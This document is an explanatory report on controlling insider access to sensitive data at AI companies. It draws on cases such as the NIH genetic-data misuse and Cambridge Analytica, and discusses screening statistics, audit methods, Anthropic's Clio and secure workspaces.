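Reviewing the changes works much better than sampling the whole dataset. If the company keeps each version and requires editors to sign their changes, reviewers can skip unchanged documents. When an editor changes 250 documents, a colleague only has to check those 250. The company can also require a second person to approve each edit before it takes effect. This would be too slow for everyday reading, but it is practical for edits because so few people make them. In the cost rule from the previous section, *s*, the share of staff who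 need access, is close to zero for write access to a finished dataset. Restricting write access therefore makes sense even at small companies that let all staff read everything.

These controls don't prevent all tampering. A contractor who rates replies adds data to the training set as part of his job. If he deliberately marks the worse reply as better, he hasn't misused any permission, and the company has a properly signed record of a false judgement. Having several raters judge the same replies independently makes one dishonest rater easier to spot, but the company pays for each extra rating. Access rules also don't stop outsiders from altering text on the public web before the company collects it.

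### Accidental exposure

A workflow reduces accidents mainly by limiting how many people have access to the data. If each person with access had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of making the data public by mistake, the chance of at least one exposure in a year would be 39% with 500 people and 2.5% with 25. These figures are invented, but the gap will be large whenever accidents are rare and independent.

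Approval does little to make the people who still have access more careful. Fireworks, the partner that exposed Cursor's records, had permission to hold them. Someone with a good purpose is just as likely to paste an access key into the wrong file. Training and blocking public links both help somewhat, though Scale AI blocked such links only after its exposed documents were discovered.

Some authorisation workflows create new chances for accidents. Under open sharing, 500 people may query one central table and never need a copy. If a company instead prepares a separate extract for each approved request, 25 people who each make 12 approved requests a year will generate 300 extracts a year. Someone can email each one, leave it in a shared folder or forget to delete it. The company avoids creating these extracts if approved users work on the central table inside a workspace that blocks downloads.

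### Side effects of restriction

Restriction makes a leak easier to investigate. If a competitor obtains the questions from a held-out test set that only 12 people can open, the company has 12 people to interview. Google would have had more than 160,000 possible suspects for some of the documents that Ding took, if his lawyers' figure is right. Restriction also makes unusual access easier to spot in the logs, because a reviewer would question a thirteenth name on a dataset with 12 approved readers but not one more name on a dataset that 400 people open each month.

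A short list is harder on the innocent people on it. After a leak, each of the 12 falls under much more suspicion than one employee among thousands would. The culprit may not even be on the list if someone has borrowed a login. Staff who expect this suspicion may stop volunteering for sensitive work, or may avoid opening files they need, as some Norwegian health workers said they had done because of the log.

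Fewer readers also means fewer people who might notice something wrong. At Ring, a colleague caught the engineer after the company's systems had failed to. Suppose each person who uses a dataset has a 1% chance each year of noticing that someone has tampered with it. The chance that at least one person notices in a year is then 87% with 200 readers and 11% with 12. Real readers aren't independent, and many will assume someone else has checked, so the benefit of a large group is smaller than this. That benefit is still a reason to let many people read training data that only a few can change.

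The people who control access may themselves have something to hide. If the head of a project is the data owner for its safety-test records, he can refuse access to a colleague who suspects that the model did worse than he reported. She can't easily appeal, because the evidence she needs is in the records. An organisation can reduce this risk by giving a separate safety or audit team a permanent right to read the records without the project head's approval. This adds a few more people who could leak them, but that risk is usually worth accepting when the records are used to decide whether a model is safe to release.

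Restriction also encourages well-meaning people to keep private copies, if only to avoid filling in the form again. Suppose Nadia's 30 days are about to end and she expects to need the conversations next month, so she saves them to her laptop. A colleague who has been waiting two weeks for approval hears about this and asks for a copy. Nadia remembers her own wait and sends it.

The company's list now shows one approved reader, whose access has expired, but two people hold the data on laptops that may be less secure than the warehouse. No log will show what they read. If a user deletes a conversation or withdraws permission for research, the company can remove the original but won't know that the copies exist. If the conversations leak, investigators will start with a list of suspects that leaves out Nadia's colleague.

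Blocking downloads prevents the easiest way of making unofficial copies, but people can still take photographs or retype notes. The company also has to make the official route less annoying than the workaround. If Nadia could renew her access in a minute, and her colleague could get a small sample on the day he asked, neither would have much reason to keep a copy. A company can look for unofficial copies by comparing how many people cite a restricted dataset with how many have approval to use it. If 40 people present results from a dataset with 12 approved readers, some of them may have used summaries that anyone could see, but others probably have copies.

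## How have people obtained restricted data with a plausible research purpose?

The best-documented cases come from outside AI companies. A management professor obtained children's genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health by applying to study a question he never investigated. A psychologist collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an app he had built for academic research, and gave it to a political consultancy.

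The insiders at Google and Ring apparently did not need a false purpose, because their ordinary accounts already gave them access to the data they wanted. An authorisation workflow removes that default access. Some people will then give up, but others may lie on the request form.

### Bryan Pesta and the NIH data

On paper, NIH has a strict authorisation workflow for the genetic data and cognitive test results it holds from about 9,500 children in the Philadelphia area. To get the data, a researcher must be a tenure-track professor or senior scientist, have their institution's backing and describe the project. An NIH committee checks the project against what the children's families agreed to. The researcher also promises to use the data only for that project and not to share it with anyone the request doesn't cover.

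In March 2018, Bryan Pesta, a professor at Cleveland State University, met John Fuerst, a graduate student, and they discussed a study of race and IQ and how to get data for it, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ* (2025). That month, Fuerst emailed Pesta that a project on sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to get data they could also use to compare races. The group believed that NIH wouldn't approve the race study, according to McIntire's New York Times investigation, *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (2026).

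On 12 April, Pesta applied to study why men's and women's brains differ in size and structure when their general cognitive ability barely differs. NIH approved the request. The question was scientifically reasonable, and a committee reading only the form would have had little reason to doubt his stated purpose. Pesta later admitted that he never reviewed the data for that purpose, according to *Bryan J. Pesta v. Laura Bloomberg, et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, 2024).

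Pesta filed two more requests for the same data that year. In July he proposed to test whether ancestry predicts mental health, and he later admitted that he hadn't reviewed the data for that either. In September he proposed to study how well polygenic scores work across ethnic groups. These scores combine the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. In his plain-language summary he named two traits, educational attainment and schizophrenia. In another part of the form, he called the first trait "educational attainment / intelligence" and said the team would analyse White and African American samples separately.

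Pesta was much franker with his own university. Eight days before the September request, he asked for a paid sabbatical to research why some people and groups are smarter than others, using genetic estimates of ancestry. The university approved the sabbatical. It was also a party to his agreements with NIH, so it had both descriptions of his plans, but apparently nobody compared them.

In August 2019, Pesta, Fuerst and two others published a paper in a journal that Pesta edited. They claimed that among people of mixed race, those with more European ancestry were more intelligent, and that genes were probably part of the reason. Mainstream geneticists have rejected the group's work as biased and unscientific. The day before publication, Pesta asked NIH to renew his July request without mentioning the paper, which the journal had already accepted. He said he thought he had to report only official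 publications in a renewal.

Researchers at other institutions complained. On 19 September 2019, NIH ordered Pesta to "immediately cease all work" with the Philadelphia data and asked how the paper fitted his third request. He replied that the request had listed intelligence as a variable and that the schizophrenia analysis was still under way.

NIH nevertheless kept approving his requests. In December it renewed the request it had just questioned. It gave him a second dataset about a year after the order to stop, while the investigation was still open. This dataset came from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which had collected brain scans and DNA from more than 11,000 children. NIH did not answer when McIntire asked why. The people approving requests may not have known about the investigation, but this is a guess.

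In May 2021, NIH found that Pesta had done research outside his July request, uploaded data to an unapproved website in the Netherlands and failed to report the 2019 paper. It suspended his access for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever imposed. Cleveland State fired him the following year.

Pesta had not yet published anything from the ABCD data when NIH suspended him, but his collaborators kept citing it. Their 2024 book mentions the study about 200 times. Pesta had kept the Philadelphia data on his home computer. He said he had destroyed it, but he wasn't certain whether Fuerst had made a copy. The group has produced at least 16 papers from the children's data. None of the files contained names or addresses, according to the ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*, but families had not agreed to this use of their children's data, and several told the Times they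 never would have.

### Pesta's defence

Pesta denies misleading NIH. He says his research interests changed over time and that he believed his third request made the new topic clear. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyer, Kelly (2026), asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that NIH punished Pesta under one request for research it had cleared under another.

That argument has some merit. In its finding about purpose, NIH compared the July request with a different paper, on Hispanic Americans. It then rejected Pesta's appeal without deciding whether his other requests covered the work. A Cleveland State official testified that Pesta could have done the research under the third request. NIH also never formally found that the first request was a lie.

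But the third request can't justify the first, because by April 2018 Pesta had already discussed the race study with Fuerst and received the email about a sneaky way in. He never did the study he described. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio concluded that none of his three requests disclosed his main research topic, and the ABCD Study's leaders told families that he "gave misleading information when applying". Both courts also rejected his claim that the university had fired him for the content of the paper.

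The emails became known only because Pesta sued his university. Without them, an investigator would have seen a researcher who moved from one topic to a related one, used an unapproved website and failed to report a paper, all of which could have been carelessness.

A committee that judges purposes more strictly may also refuse honest research for bad reasons. In *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust*, Derrington warns that deciding which researchers are legitimate and which questions are appropriate opens the system to bias and political change. But a committee could have objected to Pesta's conduct without taking a view on his subject, because he had described one study and carried out another.

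### A faked university affiliation

A former NIH official and one of the ABCD study's directors told McIntire that a researcher in China obtained the study's data in 2024 by faking an affiliation with an American university. Nobody has publicly identified the researcher or said what they did with the data. They may have wanted it for the research they described, but they lied about where they worked because NIH didn't allow people in China to have the data.

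In April 2024, NIH told its committees to reject new data requests from China and five other countries. It did so after a few requests from those countries raised doubts about the applicants' identities, according to *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. Until then, the committees had approved about 78% of requests from those countries, roughly the same rate as for everyone else.

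A ban like this gives people more reason to claim a false affiliation. A Chinese scientist with an ordinary project, who could previously have applied honestly and probably succeeded, could now get the data only by lying or by finding someone eligible to apply. The ban may still be worth having, but it makes checking affiliations more important.

### Aleksandr Kogan and Cambridge Analytica

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at Cambridge University, seems to have started with a genuine research purpose. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's complaint against Facebook (SEC, 2019), he built a Facebook app for his own research in November 2013 and at first used it only for that.

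Facebook's system was looser than NIH's. It let apps collect data about their users and those users' friends. Developers agreed not to sell the data or give it to anyone who would profit from it, but they didn't need approval for each new use.

Cambridge Analytica wanted the friends' data so that it could target American voters by personality. By 2014 Facebook was ending access to that data. New apps couldn't get it, but existing ones could keep collecting it for another year. Cambridge Analytica had no existing app, so it needed a partner with one. It first approached David Stillwell, another Cambridge academic, whose app had already gathered a large dataset for research. He refused because of data protection concerns, according to *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), a report by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Kogan then offered to do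 the work.

Stillwell's refusal protected his own dataset but not Facebook's users, because Cambridge Analytica needed only one researcher to agree. Suppose ten people have access to a dataset and each has a 5% chance of accepting an outsider's offer. The chance that at least one accepts is about 40%.

Kogan set up a company in May 2014, signed a contract the next month and converted his research app for the new project. About 270,000 Americans took its personality survey. Through them he also collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Aleksandr Kogan, an individual, and Alexander Nix*, a complaint against Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's chief executive. Facebook estimated the total at up to 87 million people worldwide.

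The FTC alleged that the app deceived its users as well. Half of the survey's participants at first refused to let the app collect their Facebook data. Kogan and his partners then added a promise that the app would not download names or other identifiable information, but it still collected the ID that links each person to their profile. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's chief executive settled. The company had gone bankrupt and didn't contest the case, and the FTC later found that it had deceived users.

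Facebook investigated after *The Guardian* reported the arrangement in December 2015, but relied on Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to tell it what data he had shared. Within days, both confirmed that Kogan had passed on personality scores, and Facebook told them to delete the data. Six months later, Kogan disclosed that he had also handed over much of the underlying data, including names and birthdays.

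ICO (2020) also found data that appeared to come from Kogan's company and Cambridge Analytica on servers and in Gmail accounts. Someone had apparently shared it with people at another company and at the Universities of Cambridge and Toronto, although investigators couldn't always confirm that it came from Kogan's app. Cambridge Analytica's staff also said some models built from the data might have survived the company's attempts at deletion. An AI company would have the same problem if someone trained a model on data obtained under a false purpose, because deleting the data would leave the model intact.

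### Four ways approval can fail

These cases involve four different failures, and approvers need different evidence to recognise each one.

| Failure | What was untrue at the time of approval | Documented example | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| False purpose | What the applicant meant to do | Pesta's request to study sex differences | Five months later, he described a different topic to his university |
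| True purpose later exceeded | Nothing, as far as anyone has shown | Kogan's research app | A new company, new terms and a paying client |
| False identity | Who the applicant was or where they worked | The faked American affiliation | The university could not have confirmed the person's post |
| Qualified applicant fronting for others | Who would use the data | Pesta's work with Fuerst | Close collaborators who could not have applied themselves |

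A false purpose is hard to tell from a true one that the researcher later exceeded, because the difference is what they intended when they applied. Suppose Nadia gets access to conversations about anxiety, notices that the chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines, and starts reading conversations about medicines instead. She has gone beyond her stated purpose, but honestly. A colleague who wanted those conversations all along and used anxiety as a pretext might leave a similar log.

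It helps to ask whether the applicant ever began the project they described. Nadia would have notes and partial results on anxiety, whereas Pesta had never reviewed the data for his first two purposes. Honest researchers also abandon projects, so never starting one doesn't prove the applicant lied, but it is a reason to ask questions. It is more suspicious when the person keeps the data and publishes on something else.

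Fronting, in which a qualified researcher applies for data on behalf of people who couldn't get it themselves, can succeed even if the committee checks the applicant's qualifications perfectly. Pesta was a professor at a real university, and nobody else in his group could have obtained the data. British authorities had blocked one of his co-authors, the Danish blogger Emil Kirkegaard, from the country's genetic data because they didn't consider him a bona fide researcher.

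Fronting isn't always obvious even to the people involved. Pesta told NIH that its staff had said Fuerst, as his research assistant, didn't need a separate application. If so, the rules didn't clearly distinguish an assistant helping with an approved project from an outsider using a professor's access for his own project. NIH later held Pesta responsible for data that Fuerst apparently had and refused to destroy.

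### How often does this happen?

NIH says it has approved more than 92,000 requests for access since 2007. McIntire reports that, over the same period, government records show at least 63 incidents in which NIH improperly released data, researchers used it for unapproved purposes or someone left it vulnerable to theft. That is about one recorded incident for every 1,460 approvals.

The 78% approval rate is rough because organisations count requests differently. GAO reports about 47,200 requests to NIH's restricted repositories in the 2023 fiscal year. If committees approved 78% of them, that year would account for 40% of NIH's total approvals since 2007. NIH's total may leave out renewals that GAO's figure includes.

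GAO also gives a breakdown of 40 violations that NIH confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024.

| Type of violation | Number |
|---|---|
| Published paper didn't cite the NIH database | 10 |
| Research outside the approved request | 7 |
| Security breach, such as a compromised server | 7 |
| Research outside the limits on reuse, such as for-profit research | 3 |
| Unapproved people had access | 3 |
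| Data still contained identifying details | 3 |
| Other | 7 |

Most of these cases don't involve lying to a committee. GAO didn't consider a missing citation to be a data management or security violation, a hacked server isn't evidence that the researcher was dishonest, and the "other" group includes faults in NIH's own systems. Deception is most likely in the 13 cases that involved research outside the request, research outside the limits on reuse, or access by unapproved people. Even there, some researchers may have misunderstood the rules or pursued an interesting result beyond what was approved.

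The true number of violations is probably higher than either count, because NIH learns of them from researchers who report themselves, committees that review progress updates and whistleblowers. Someone who lied to get the data is unlikely to report themselves, and can leave an awkward paper out of an update, as Pesta did. NIH doesn't proactively audit whether researchers follow its security requirements, and GAO concluded that it may be missing violations that researchers don't report.

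Whistleblowers can report misuse only if they see evidence of it. The researchers who complained about Pesta had read his paper, and the ABCD Study's leaders learned that their data had been misused when a researcher told them about social media posts. If the group had kept its results private, NIH might never have found out. Kirkegaard wrote in an email that unpublished analyses would still be useful to the group. A thief who wants data for a competitor or a government has even less reason to publish.

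The faked affiliation shows the same weakness. NIH told GAO that none of the 40 violations involved China or the other five restricted countries. The fraud may have happened after the count ended in May 2024, or NIH may not have found or confirmed it by then.

### How far the comparison holds

An AI company can confirm identities much more easily than NIH can. Nadia's employer checked who she was when it hired her, pays her every month and gave her the account she applies from, so a stranger can't pass as a member of the research team just by naming it on a form. The risk of impersonation is greater with contractors and partners, whose own companies may be the only ones to have checked them, and when someone uses another person's login.

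The company can also see more of the applicant's work than NIH can. NIH's committee couldn't see what Pesta had told his university about his sabbatical. Nadia's data owner can read her team's plans or ask her manager what she is working on. If Nadia lied about why she wanted the data, her story would have to match what her colleagues already know, or they would have to lie too.

However, an AI company is worse placed to refuse requests. An NIH committee member has usually never met the applicant and loses little by refusing. Nadia's approver is a colleague, who can spot an odd request from her more easily but will find it harder to turn down.

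Research inside an AI company also changes direction quickly. A stated purpose such as "find out why the model fails" could justify opening almost any dataset, and a narrower one may be out of date within days. The company would punish many honest researchers if it treated every departure from the stated purpose as misconduct, but if it excused every departure, anyone could use Pesta's explanation that his interests had changed.

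Deadlines make careful review harder. NIH's committees together receive about 190 requests per working day, based on GAO's figures, and applicants often expect to wait months. Researchers at an AI company may need an answer within hours because a training run starts that evening. An approver under that pressure can confirm that the project is real but may not have time to ask whether it needs this data or who else will use it.

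Fronting may be the most likely failure inside an AI company, although this judgement is based on how such companies work, not on recorded cases. A researcher who has access can run a search for a teammate who doesn't, or list an outside partner's project as her own. Both people may see this as ordinary help. The applicant's identity and the project are real, and the approver knows the applicant, so the request would pass the checks that are easiest for a company to make.

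Much of an AI company's research also stays inside the company, so outsiders can't notice when a result doesn't match the approved purpose. Colleagues might notice, but only if they know what purpose the researcher gave the data owner. Under compartmentalisation, they may not know the project exists.

A company could therefore go for years without discovering a false request. If 25 approved users each made 12 successful requests a year, or 300 in total, the company would find about one incident of any kind every five years at NIH's recorded rate. Incidents involving deception would be rarer. Managers could easily take the years without a discovered incident as proof that their approvers were good at spotting lies.

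## How can a stated purpose be tested, and the damage from a false one limited?

Approvers can check the facts around a request and release less data, though they can't see what the applicant intends. Releasing less data usually helps more than asking harder questions, because it limits the damage even when the approver believes a lie.

### Reviewing one request

Suppose Omar, a colleague of Nadia's, applies for the full logs of every conversation from the past six months. His stated purpose is "to study refusals", meaning replies in which the chatbot declines to help. This is ordinary safety work, but it would also make a good pretext, because the logs contain everything users typed, including requests that got past the safeguards.

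The data owner first checks that the project exists. A team plan that names Omar and was written before his request is better evidence than one he wrote that morning. This check takes minutes and will expose an invented project, but it won't show whether Omar is using a real project as cover for another purpose.

She then asks whether he needs all these fields. "Refusals" is a topic to which almost any conversation could be relevant, so she asks for a question that the data could answer. Omar suggests "How often does the chatbot refuse harmless questions about medicines?" To answer that, he needs the user's message, a few earlier messages, the reply, the date and the model version. He doesn't need usernames, locations or uploaded files.

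Omar also can't read six months of conversations. A random sample of 5,000 refusals about medicines, with personal details removed, would probably be enough. If the chatbot was wrong to refuse in 10% of the sample, the true share would almost certainly be between 9% and 11%. A sample is much worse for finding rare cases. If one in 10,000 refusals is of a particular kind, the sample has only a 39% chance of containing any. If Omar is looking for rare cases, he may have a good reason to want more data, but he should be able to say what they are, and a program could then search for them.

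Removing personal details makes the sample safer but not anonymous. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They deleted messages in which people explicitly described themselves, then had a language model guess each user's country, gender and age group from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The first 5% of a history contained most of the clues to country and gender.

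Guessing someone's gender is much less than identifying them, and the model mistook half the women for men. The paper is also inconsistent about whether place names stayed in the text, which would have made countries easier to guess. But the result is a good reason to draw Omar's 5,000 conversations from 5,000 different people, so that he never sees a long history of any one person. If he needs to follow users across conversations to see whether they rephrase a refused question, the data owner should treat that as a separate and riskier request.

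Next, she asks who else will handle the data. Omar names a colleague and an outside firm that will label the refusals. The colleague can apply under her own name. The firm may need only 500 conversations, and its staff can label them on the company's system instead of receiving a file. Asking for names won't stop someone who plans to pass the data on secretly, but it makes clear to an honest applicant that the approval covers only him.

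Finally, she asks what Omar will produce and when. He promises a table of refusal rates and a two-page memo within 30 days. That deadline can serve as the approval's expiry date, when the data owner can ask for the table and memo.

Omar's request now covers 5,000 redacted conversations, rather than every conversation in six months, and names two people and a labelling firm as the recipients. The smaller set is nearly as useful to him if his stated purpose is true, but it denies him most of what he wanted if he was after the logs for a competitor or a particular person's chats, even though nobody has caught him lying.

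### Why screening misses

Even good reviewers will mostly flag honest people, because dishonest requests are rare. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests, 10 of them in bad faith, and reviewers catch 80% of the bad requests and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. They would flag 8 bad requests and about 500 honest ones, and let 2 bad ones pass.

Stricter reviewers catch more bad requests but cast suspicion on many more honest applicants.

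| Reviewers | Bad requests caught | Honest requests flagged | Chance that a flag is right | Bad requests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catch 50%, wrongly flag 1% | 5 | 100 | 4.8% | 5 |
| Middling: catch 80%, wrongly flag 5% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 2 |
| Strict: catch 90%, wrongly flag 20% | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% | 1 |

Replacing the middling reviewers with strict ones would catch one more bad request and flag 1,500 more honest ones. If each flag takes two hours to follow up, that adds 3,000 hours of work. An AI reviewer might do the work more cheaply, but most of its flags would still be wrong unless it made far fewer mistakes.

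At this rate, a company that handles 300 requests a year would receive a bad one about once every three years. Its middling reviewers would wrongly flag about 15 honest requests a year. They would have almost no real cases to learn from, and after a few years of false alarms they might reasonably stop taking flags seriously.

Rejected applicants can also try again. If the eight people whose bad requests were caught all rewrite them, and reviewers again catch 80%, one or two more will get through. Keeping refused requests on file helps, because a reviewer who sees both versions can ask why the purpose changed.

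Because so many flags are false alarms, a flag should lead to another question or a smaller release of data rather than an accusation. Smaller releases can also limit the damage more than screening does. If each approved applicant received a million conversations, the two bad requests that get past the middling reviewers would expose 2 million. If the company instead gave every applicant a random 5,000 and caught none of the ten bad requests, they would expose 50,000 in total.

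The random draw also protects individuals. Someone looking for one conversation among 100 million would have a one-in-20,000 chance of finding it in a sample of 5,000. This works only if the company draws the sample, because if Omar can write the search himself, he can search for a neighbour's name.

### Finding a work reason for each access

When Omar's 30 days end, his access should stop even if he hasn't finished. The data owner can then ask for the memo. If he has a half-finished table of refusal rates, she can easily renew his access. If he has nothing, as Pesta would have had for his first two stated purposes, she should find out what he did with the data before renewing his access.

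She could also check what Omar opened, but nobody can read every log by hand. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, automated part of this work for hospital records. They reasoned that if someone opened a record for work, the hospital's database probably contained the reason. If Dr Dave opened Alice's record and Alice had an appointment with him, the appointment explains the access. An appointment with another doctor explains it only if the database connects that doctor to Dave.

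The method works as follows.

1. The system starts from the patient in a log entry and looks for a chain of records that leads to the employee who opened the file. The chain might run from Alice to her appointment, from the appointment to Dr Mike, and from Dr Mike to Dr Dave, who works in the same department.
2. It turns each common kind of chain into a template that can explain many accesses. An administrator reviews the templates and removes any that make no sense.
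3. It fills some gaps by grouping employees who often open the same patients' records. This matters for nurses, because hospitals usually book appointments under the doctor's name.
4. It sets aside every access that a template explains, so auditors can concentrate on the rest.

Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, which covered about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. It explained over 94% of the accesses made on the last day.

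That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most accesses were repeats and the system counted an earlier look at the same record as an explanation. An employee who had already snooped on a neighbour's record would therefore have an explanation for opening it again. An employee's first access to a record is a better test, and appointments, visits and documents written by the employee explained only about 11% of those.

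Adding the employee groups and records of laboratory tests, medicines and X-rays raised this to 73%. But more explanations meant more false ones. To measure them, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed in an equal number of fake accesses that paired employees and patients at random. With one set of employee groups, adding the extra records lowered the share of explained accesses that were real from about 93% to 66%. Random pairs are easier to spot than real snooping, because snoopers tend to look up colleagues, relatives and neighbours, and may have a work connection with them.

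If the 94% rate held all week, up to 270,000 accesses would still need an explanation. Many would be legitimate. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included those of anaesthetists and of the nurses who help with drips across the hospital, whose work the database didn't fully record. An auditor could use the list of unexplained accesses to decide what to investigate first, but an unexplained access wouldn't be enough reason to punish someone.

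Fabbri later founded a company, Maize Analytics, based on the method. In a slide in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), he advertises that it filters out 95–99% of accesses. Independent evidence is more limited. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that early research on such audits used logs with little context, focused on single providers and lacked validated measures of success.

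An AI company has no appointments to explain why Omar opened a stranger's conversation, but an authorisation workflow can create a similar record. When the company draws his sample, it can record the 5,000 conversation numbers beside his project and the names of the approved readers. A program can then mark any access to those conversations by those people during the 30 days as explained. If Omar opens anything else, it goes on a short list for an auditor to check.

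This record wouldn't reveal why Omar reads the conversations in his sample, or what he does with them afterwards.

### Getting answers without the conversations

Many questions about conversations can be answered without anyone reading the conversations. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. A program removed personal details, and language models sorted the messages into categories such as work and non-work. The researchers saw only the categories, but could still report that 4.2% of messages were about computer programming and 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection.

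A study of ChatGPT use compared jobs and levels of education using a data clean room, a closed system that combines sensitive datasets and returns only results for groups. The clean room ran only queries approved in advance, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. An approver can judge a query more reliably than a stated purpose, because the query determines what the applicant will receive.

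Omar could get his refusal rate this way. But he would have to define the categories first, so he might miss a kind of refusal he hadn't thought of. Anthropic designed Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, for exploring data without predefined categories.

In Clio, a language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. A program groups similar answers and discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts. A model then writes a title and short description for each remaining group, and another check removes any group whose description still contains private information. The analyst sees the descriptions and the size of each group.

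In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested the system on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew. It reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate check on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. They estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the computing would cost much less than a day of Omar's time.

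Clio can also colour each group by its share of refusals, so Omar could see where the chatbot refuses unusually often. Anthropic used Clio on a similar problem, mistakes by its safety classifiers. The classifiers were wrongly flagging combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons and requests for help with CVs, and they were missing translations of sexually explicit text.

If Omar's stated purpose were false, he would get only a list of topics, which is much safer than giving him the logs. But the features that protect users also hide things from honest researchers. For example, Clio discards small groups, so it can't find an isolated extreme case of misuse.

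Anthropic runs Clio under different rules for safety investigations. It keeps small groups of conversations, skips the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff link results back to accounts. Designated staff can then read flagged conversations. Anthropic's statement that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations applies to the tool's use in research. Whether Clio protects people from insiders therefore depends on which version the insider can use.

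### Letting outsiders use Clio

In 2026, Anthropic let a Stanford research laboratory, an Oxford research laboratory and the evaluator METR design their own studies with the tool. Each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations it studied, people were delegating work that affected others or was hard to undo.

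Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes an authorisation workflow around the tool. Each research team submitted its research questions and settings, tested them on WildChat, a public collection of AI chats, and revised them. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version. Anthropic then ran the study itself and read every group description before releasing the results. It edited or withheld between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, including descriptions of how users had got round its safeguards.

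Anthropic judged the risk from a malicious researcher to be small. Researchers never run the tool or see a conversation, so they would have to hide their intentions in the study's design. The test on public chats would then show what their questions produced. This is a better check than reading a statement of purpose, because the reviewers see the output before any private data is used.

The process was slow by an AI company's standards and took a lot of staff time. It also made honest mistakes harder to catch. Internal teams usually revise their questions many times over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. WildChat contains more casual and creative chats than Claude's real traffic, so some questions worked when tested on WildChat but gave misleading results on the real traffic. Anthropic removed all the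 answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording was at fault.

Omar could easily make a similar mistake. If he asks what was wrong with each refusal, the model will find fault with good refusals too, because he hasn't given it another option. He should let it answer "nothing". A small sample is useful even when a summary answers most of the question, so he should also read a few hundred redacted conversations to see whether he agrees with the model.

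### Clio's critics

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker could sometimes recover a person's medical history from Clio's summaries. The tests used a local copy of Clio and artificial medical chats. Anthropic accepted that this class of attack posed a risk but commented on how feasible it was. It said it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on who could use the system.

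Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit from a laboratory at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's results. They identified nobody, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't rule out their attack, and that giving outside researchers access means more people have a reason to try it. The two sides mostly disagree about how capable an attacker to plan for. Anthropic thinks the attack is possible but too difficult to be worth the effort, while its critics think an audit is most useful when it assumes an unusually capable attacker.

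*Urania* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that Clio's protections are heuristic. They seem to work in tests but have no mathematical guarantee. Urania is an alternative built on differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the results. Tamkin and colleagues had found it difficult to apply such guarantees to detailed written descriptions. Urania instead has a language model extract keywords, then groups and counts them using methods that carry the guarantee. In the paper's own simple test, it was more robust than a simplified version of Clio.

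A company that publishes its summaries should take these criticisms seriously, because anyone can study the summaries for as long as they like. The criticisms matter less to a data owner choosing between giving Omar summaries and giving him raw logs, because with the logs he could read somebody's medical history without an attack.

### Secure workspaces

Some work requires reading the text. Omar can't tell from a group's title whether a refusal was reasonable, so he may need to read the conversation in a secure workspace that blocks downloads. A person or program checks any result, such as a table for his memo, before he takes it out.

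NIH's All of Us programme shows how a workspace can fail to stop data from leaving. The programme collects health data from more than a million volunteers, and approved researchers analyse it online. Its rules prohibit them from downloading detailed data about individual participants. Auditors from the US health department's inspector general found that the system displayed a warning but let researchers continue if they ticked a box that began "I understand the data use policies", as quoted in FedScoop's *NIH database needs cybersecurity improvements, watchdog finds*. The auditors started a prohibited download this way themselves, according to Digital Health Insights.

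All of Us checked who could enter but relied on researchers' word about what they took out. The tick-box would have stopped some careless researchers and made it harder for others to plead ignorance, but someone who had already lied on an application would probably tick it anyway.

NIH accepted the auditors' recommendation to add a control that prevents these downloads, and HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity* lists it as implemented on 17 April 2026. The auditors had also found that the system didn't stop users from logging in from abroad without verified approval, and they list their recommendation on this as implemented too.

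Even if downloads are blocked, researchers' results need to be checked before they can be taken out. A table of refusal rates by topic is probably safe, but a "results" file with 5,000 rows could be a copy of the dataset. Small numbers can also expose individuals. In Anthropic's example, the tool hides any category with too few users. But if the results for a group of 100 conversations show 70% with "low" frustration and 29% with "medium", anyone can work out that the remaining conversation was "high".

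A program can catch files that are too large and counts that are too small. A person may still have to read the memo, because Omar might quote a user whose story makes them recognisable. Human review takes time, so the company should reserve it for data that needs it. If Omar creates new tables inside the workspace, labels like those in Meta's Policy Zones could keep the original restrictions attached to the new tables.

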